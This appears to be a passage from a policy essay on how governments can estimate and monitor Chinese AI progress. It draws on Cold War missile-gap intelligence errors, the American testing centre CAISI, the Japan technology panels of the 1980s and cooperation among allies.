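Eight years after underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, American intelligence overestimated its missile force. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Americans began to fear a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles expected in mid-1961 |
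|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 already in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The actual number comes from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The September figure comes from *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which followed new evidence, especially satellite photographs. The Soviet Union had decided to deploy only a few of its bulky first missiles and wait for a better one.

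Analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but very little about production and deployment. In August 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reported that analysts couldn't positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. It still set out three possible programmes, which would have 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The CIA's director thought the middle one was closest to the truth.

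The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) explains that analysts refused to treat a lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that nothing had been deployed. The Army's intelligence chief objected at the time that this led to unrealistic overestimates.

A calculation supports the Army's view. The 1961 estimate assumed eight launchers at a typical site, so 160 launchers would have needed about 20 sites. If American intelligence had looked properly at only a tenth of the places where sites might be, the chance of missing all 20 would have been 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. Finding nothing would then have lowered the probability of a large programme from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. Analysts looking for large AI data centres should likewise record where they searched as well as what they found.

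### Who gains from the estimate

The Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates. In December 1960 it expected up to 950 Soviet missiles by mid-1964, but the real number levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965. Even after the satellite photographs, it thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the Air Force benefited from a large Soviet threat, and that John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the gap in 1960, preferred the Air Force's figures. It accepts that the motives of both are hard to establish. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

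Part of the confusion came from mixing up what Moscow could build with what it probably would build. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress estimates only of what Moscow could build. Analysts should always give separate estimates of what an AI company could do and what it probably will do. For example, the 28,000 H100 chips that Z.ai could have rented with its research budget are an upper limit, not a forecast.

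People who want more money for American AI gain from exaggerating Chinese progress, while officials who introduced export controls may gain from playing it down. An agency can protect its analysts from this pressure by having them record their probabilities before they learn which policy the minister favours. It should also publish dissents next to each dissenter's past forecasting scores.

Leaning towards the worst case also has drawbacks. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to develop the bomb without enough caution, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The paper also says Western observers have often overestimated Chinese AI, though DeepSeek's R1 is an obvious exception.

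The record of nuclear estimates doesn't justify adjusting AI estimates up or down by a fixed amount. Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, calculated that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. But estimates were less accurate for large programmes and for those that relied heavily on imports, and Chinese AI is large and dependent on foreign chips.

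### When the rival is running a different race

Both Cold War errors involved mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and works as you do. American analysts expected the Soviet bomb to follow America's timetable. The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* based its estimate of Moscow's missile goals partly on the number of missiles needed to destroy American bomber bases. An American planner might have reasoned that way, but Moscow did not build such a force.

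The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* makes a similar complaint about AI, that Americans judge China by benchmark scores, the size of data centres and the expected date of AGI. China has often won markets with products that were good enough and very cheap, so the foundation expects Americans to be surprised again.

Brookings describes Chinese AI activity that the usual measures miss. Companies are competing on efficiency and adoption, and are also putting AI into physical products such as cars, delivery drones and humanoid robots. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, although such phones have had trouble getting access to major apps like WeChat.

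Benchmarks would miss most of this, so governments shouldn't use the capability lag as their only measure, but they should still measure it. The most powerful models still matter most for hacking, and some leaders of Chinese companies want to build AGI, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba. Assuming that China cares only about adoption could be as serious a mistake as assuming that it cares only about AGI.

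Governments should therefore keep a separate estimate of how widely AI is used. They could forecast, for example, whether a survey independent of Chinese local officials will show by the end of 2027 that at least half of large Chinese manufacturers use AI agents every day.

### Preparing for surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend a form of red teaming in which scientists and engineers take the rival's place and work under its limits. A government could give a team only the chips a Chinese company can get and ask it to build the best model it can. If the team does much better than expected, analysts should give better methods a higher starting probability. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that such exercises fail when participants don't know the rival well and play themselves, so the team should include people who have worked in Chinese laboratories.

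The essay also proposes a permanent devil's advocate who makes decision-makers consider unlikely events. This is cheap, but colleagues may stop listening to someone whose job is to disagree. Rotating the role and scoring the advocate's forecasts like everyone else's would probably work better. The essay doesn't measure how well its methods work, whereas Friedman's short training at least worked in a randomised test.

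Its most useful advice may be to review the decisions as well as the forecasts. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute policymakers' surprise at R1 to too little contact with the researchers who understood Chinese progress. After a surprise, reviewers should ask who received a warning and why there was no plan. Otherwise, officials who failed to act can blame the analysts.

Officials can also agree in advance what they will do at each level of probability. If Firm X's suspected model would be dangerous in the hands of hackers, a cyber defence agency could warn software companies once the estimate passes 40 per cent and start emergency repairs to government systems at 70 per cent.

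## Which bodies should do the monitoring

A government could assign the monitoring of foreign AI companies to an intelligence agency, a technical body that tests models, an open-source centre outside the intelligence services, or a group it shares with allies. None of these does every part of the work well, so most governments will need more than one. The ratings below are rough and based mainly on American experience.

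| | Intelligence agency | Testing body | Open-source centre | Group of allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Best | Some, if staff have clearances | Little or none | Only what members share |
| Technical skill | Strong on interception, weaker on AI | Best on models | Best on languages and documents | Uneven, but members can specialise |
| Speed | Hours for a warning, months for a reviewed estimate | About a week at best so far | Days | Slow without agreed tests |
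| Public credibility | Low, because the evidence is secret | High if it publishes its methods | High if others can check its sources | High when members publish jointly |
| Political pressure | Strong and hard to see | Strong but easier to see | Depends on who funds it | Weaker, since no one government controls the result |

Only an intelligence agency can combine secret sources with all the others, but American agencies are badly placed to do some other parts of the monitoring. CSET points out that Title 50, the part of American law that governs them, inhibits "net assessment", which compares foreign abilities with American ones. Measuring the capability lag requires this kind of comparison.

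Hiring is a problem too. According to SCSP's *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, security rules keep out many qualified people because they have lived in China. The top of the senior civil service pay scale was $226,300 in 2022, when some AI researchers already earned over $1 million.

### Three American proposals

CSET proposes a National S&T Analysis Center that would sit outside the intelligence agencies and be independent like the National Science Foundation. It would work mainly or only from open sources. Besides following foreign science, it would help officials decide what research to fund and detect unwanted technology transfers. CSET argues that the intelligence agencies have neglected open sources since the end of the Cold War because they prefer their own classified collection.

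The Foreign Broadcast Information Service is a good counterexample. It belonged to the CIA for most of its existence and translated foreign media for scholars as well as officials. CSET itself says many people regard it as a major Cold War asset. But the public service ended in 2013, which supports CSET's view that an intelligence agency will eventually let such work decline.

SCSP proposes two bodies. One is an open-source organisation, which could be an independent agency, a new member of the intelligence community or an office under the Director of National Intelligence. It would employ people with and without security clearances. The other is a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, which would forecast economic and technological developments, warn American companies of threats and work closely with policymakers. SCSP cares less about where the open-source organisation sits than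 about whether intelligence analysts listen to it. This is probably the right priority, because the facts about DeepSeek were public before January 2025, and an outside centre that nobody in government read would not have prevented the surprise.

The most specific proposal is in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a paper for the think tank CNAS. The proposal would require the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and to have any classified parts ready for officials within 96 hours. The rule would cover at least seven developers, and Congress would give CAISI, the American testing centre, $10–20 million a year for the work. Remler wants the assessments to focus on what a model can do, because a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American one is better.

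If all seven developers released models as often as Z.ai, CAISI would have about 46 assessments a year to write, at roughly $220,000 to $430,000 each. The money looks adequate, but the three-day deadline is very tight. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it, and its fastest assessments have taken a week. Weights can also arrive late. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after the model, so a tester with three days would have had to send its private questions to someone else's servers. A more realistic schedule would be a short preliminary result within 72 hours, covering hacking and obvious security flaws, and a full assessment within a month of the weights' release.

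The US government has adopted few of these proposals. The centres proposed by CSET and SCSP do not appear to exist. The closest existing body is the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology under the Director of National Intelligence, which The Cipher Brief suggested turning into a techno-economic centre. A bill introduced in November 2025 would require annual reports on Chinese AI, and a House draft spending bill would require the State Department to name China's leading AI companies, according to the South China Morning Post.

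President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models and put the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA in charge. Remler proposed classified tests of Chinese models at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have the computers needed. CISA is currently a weak partner because the administration has cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center.

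### CAISI's mandate and resources

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to evaluate the security risks of Chinese frontier models. It told CAISI to study how closely these models follow the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

CAISI also has voluntary agreements to test American models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and revised ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements help with monitoring China, because CAISI needs American models to measure how far Chinese models lag behind.

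CAISI is small for this job. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, and a government loan brings its funding for the year to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to the same article. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80–90 million a year.

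In June, a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

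Political interference has probably damaged CAISI more than lack of money has. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of the parent agency has been filling in since. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again in a letter released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first new assessment of the summer came out two weeks later.

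Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the administration had removed CAISI's leaders and blocked its reports, and how it would measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test for them in future. The phrase "as appropriate" gives the department some room to withhold such findings. These findings reveal little about how capable a model is, but if the government can leave them out, it can leave out other results too.

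After the June instruction, CAISI still published evaluations of Chinese models, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, and a rating of GLM-5.3. ABC News's November report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad where China is concerned. The pause seems to have mainly affected reports about American models.

By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited an official who attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News they feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped for more influence and money.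 Both could happen. Officials would hear warnings sooner, but outsiders would have less reason to believe what the centre published.

The same month, Trump made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar, to coordinate efforts to keep America ahead. Clayton therefore oversees the agencies that estimate Chinese progress while also leading the policy that will be judged using those estimates.

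### China's collection system

China has a much larger system for this work. CSET traces it to statutes of 1958 and says it supported the development of China's nuclear weapons. Beijing sets the direction, but separate, interlocking organisations at every level of government do the work. CSET puts the total at about 100,000 people, including field operatives. In its proposal for an American centre, it gives a figure of more than 60,000 for collectors and analysts alone. Both figures are imprecise, and neither is a count of the people who follow AI.

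Chinese officials turn to open sources first, while American agencies treat them as support for secret reporting. The Chinese word *qingbao* (情报) means both "intelligence" and "information", which may help explain the difference. China's open-source workforce includes specialists in all the relevant sciences and has more than a dozen professional journals. Its managers measure its output and ask the officials and companies that use its work what they need.

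The system is also meant to acquire technology. Science diplomats at Chinese embassies, for example, send home leads on foreign technologies that Chinese firms might want. CSET argues that an American centre would have to track these technology transfers to understand what China can do, so it would have to do more than read publications.

There is little public evidence on how the system follows American AI companies. Its central institute, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, has published an index of national AI innovation that ranks the United States first and China second. Chinese companies do much of the detailed monitoring for themselves. Remler says they closely follow discussions in Silicon Valley, and when a new Claude model launched, MiniMax redirected much of its alleged distillation traffic to it within a day. The Chinese government can presumably ask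 these companies what they have learned.

Despite its many collectors, China was surprised by ChatGPT in 2022, and its developers were badly behind. OpenAI had by then been publishing papers on its language models for years. Perhaps the collectors missed the significance of those papers, or perhaps they reported it and nobody acted. Either way, Washington shouldn't assume that it needs 100,000 people for this work.

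### The panels that studied Japan

The United States has tried a much cheaper method. From the mid-1980s, the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC, originally called JTECH) sent American experts to study Japanese research in one field at a time. JTEC (1992) lists subjects from biotechnology and mechatronics in 1985 to nuclear power in 1990 and space robotics in 1991. A companion programme, WTEC, later covered other countries.

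Each panel read the foreign literature, visited laboratories, presented its findings at a workshop and wrote a report. Members came from government, industry and universities. A panel on satellite communications in the early 1990s, for example, included people from NASA, the Commerce Department and COMSAT Laboratories. The experts kept their ordinary jobs, so the government could use their knowledge without matching their salaries.

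An NSF grant of $1,625,997 paid for studies of nine technologies between 1992 and 1995, or about $180,000 each (roughly $400,000 in today's money). A later grant of $5,276,409 for 2004–08 covered at least nine study tours and several workshops, so each tour cost at most about $590,000 at the time, on average. Other sponsors may have added money, but even twice these amounts would be small compared with the cost of one satellite.

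It is harder to say whether the panels were right. They judged how Japanese research would affect American competitiveness over the following 10 to 15 years, and nobody seems to have checked those judgements against what happened. A later NSF grant summary says many people considered the method the best available, but this is the programme's assessment of itself.

One panel's findings can be partly checked. Edward Feigenbaum, who had warned about Japan in 1983, led a JTEC study of Japanese knowledge-based systems ten years later. The panel correctly concluded that the Fifth Generation project had done little to advance AI. By then the project had run its ten-year course, so the same visit would have been far more useful in 1986.

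Panels would work less well on Chinese AI companies than they did on Japanese laboratories. Japan was an ally whose laboratories welcomed visitors, whereas Chinese authorities have restricted even investors' access to DeepSeek. A panel that takes a year to report would also miss several generations of models. But panels could still review Chinese progress once a year, using papers and open weights where they can't arrange visits, and each panel should record forecasts to be scored later.

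### Allies and smaller states

Allies already share some of the work. The United States and ten other governments belong to a network in which technical agencies compare ways of testing AI. Remler finds the network useful but says that some members hedge between Washington and Beijing and that it has no mandate to share intelligence. He proposes monthly meetings of a smaller group, starting with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan. Within four months, the group would begin work on common tests, coordinated publication and joint action. He says its members should dissolve it if it produces nothing measurable in a year.

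In June, Remler complained that the British institute had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. The next month, the institute published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, and revealed that it had been testing open-weight models internally since at least 2025. Britain had therefore been collecting evidence without sharing it with the public or smaller allies.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the best example so far of allied monitoring. It took a week, and neither government could change the results without the other noticing. But two institutes that run the same benchmark may make the same mistake, so each should also keep some private tests.

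A smaller state can't afford spy satellites or an institute as large as Britain's, but it can download the same Chinese model weights as everyone else. Half a dozen engineers and analysts could test new models in the national language and on copies of the government's software, which no American or British institute is likely to do for it. They could take chip counts and data centre estimates from public databases. In an EU country, they could also ask the AI Office what it has learned from providers.

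Some smaller states have evidence that the large ones need. The Netherlands can ask ASML about its chip-making machines in China, and Taiwan and South Korea can ask their firms about chips and memory. Malaysia and Singapore can check who uses the data centres on their territory. Much of the uncertainty about smuggled and rented chips concerns these two countries, but neither is in Remler's first group. Washington should offer them test results in exchange for records, even if it doesn't trust them with secrets.

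Victims of attacks also learn things that tests can't show. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korean investigators may now know more about how criminals use Chinese models than any testing institute.

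### A minimum working arrangement

A large country could do the essential work with three small bodies:

- A testing body with about $20 million a year for foreign models. Its head should have a fixed term, and the law should require it to publish its findings, with exceptions only for details that would help attackers.
- An open-source centre of about 40 people outside the intelligence services. It would include the 15 or so readers needed to follow company documents, as well as specialists in chips and satellite images. It would save documents before they disappear and publish most of its work.
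- A group of about 15 cleared analysts inside an intelligence agency. They would combine the public evidence with secret sources, give probabilities and keep score.

At $300,000 a person, the second and third would cost about $12 million and $5 million. The total of $37 million a year is less than an eighth of what Z.ai spent on research in the first half of 2026. This total excludes satellites and secret collection, which the government would pay for anyway.

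One named official should receive the group's estimates and have the authority to alert other departments the same day. That person shouldn't also be in charge of promoting the country's AI industry. The testing body should exchange unpublished results with at least two allies, so it can compare its findings with theirs before a crisis.

Governments should check at least once a year for signs that the arrangement is failing:

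- Ministers learn about an important foreign model from the news.
- Full assessments regularly take more than a month after a model's weights become available.
- The testing body loses two heads within a year, as CAISI did in 2026.
- It stops publishing one kind of result without explaining why.
- Every published finding happens to support the government's current policy.
- The analysts no longer record their forecasts, or nobody scores them.
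- Engineers leave faster than the testing body can replace them.
- Allies hold meetings but exchange nothing they haven't already published.
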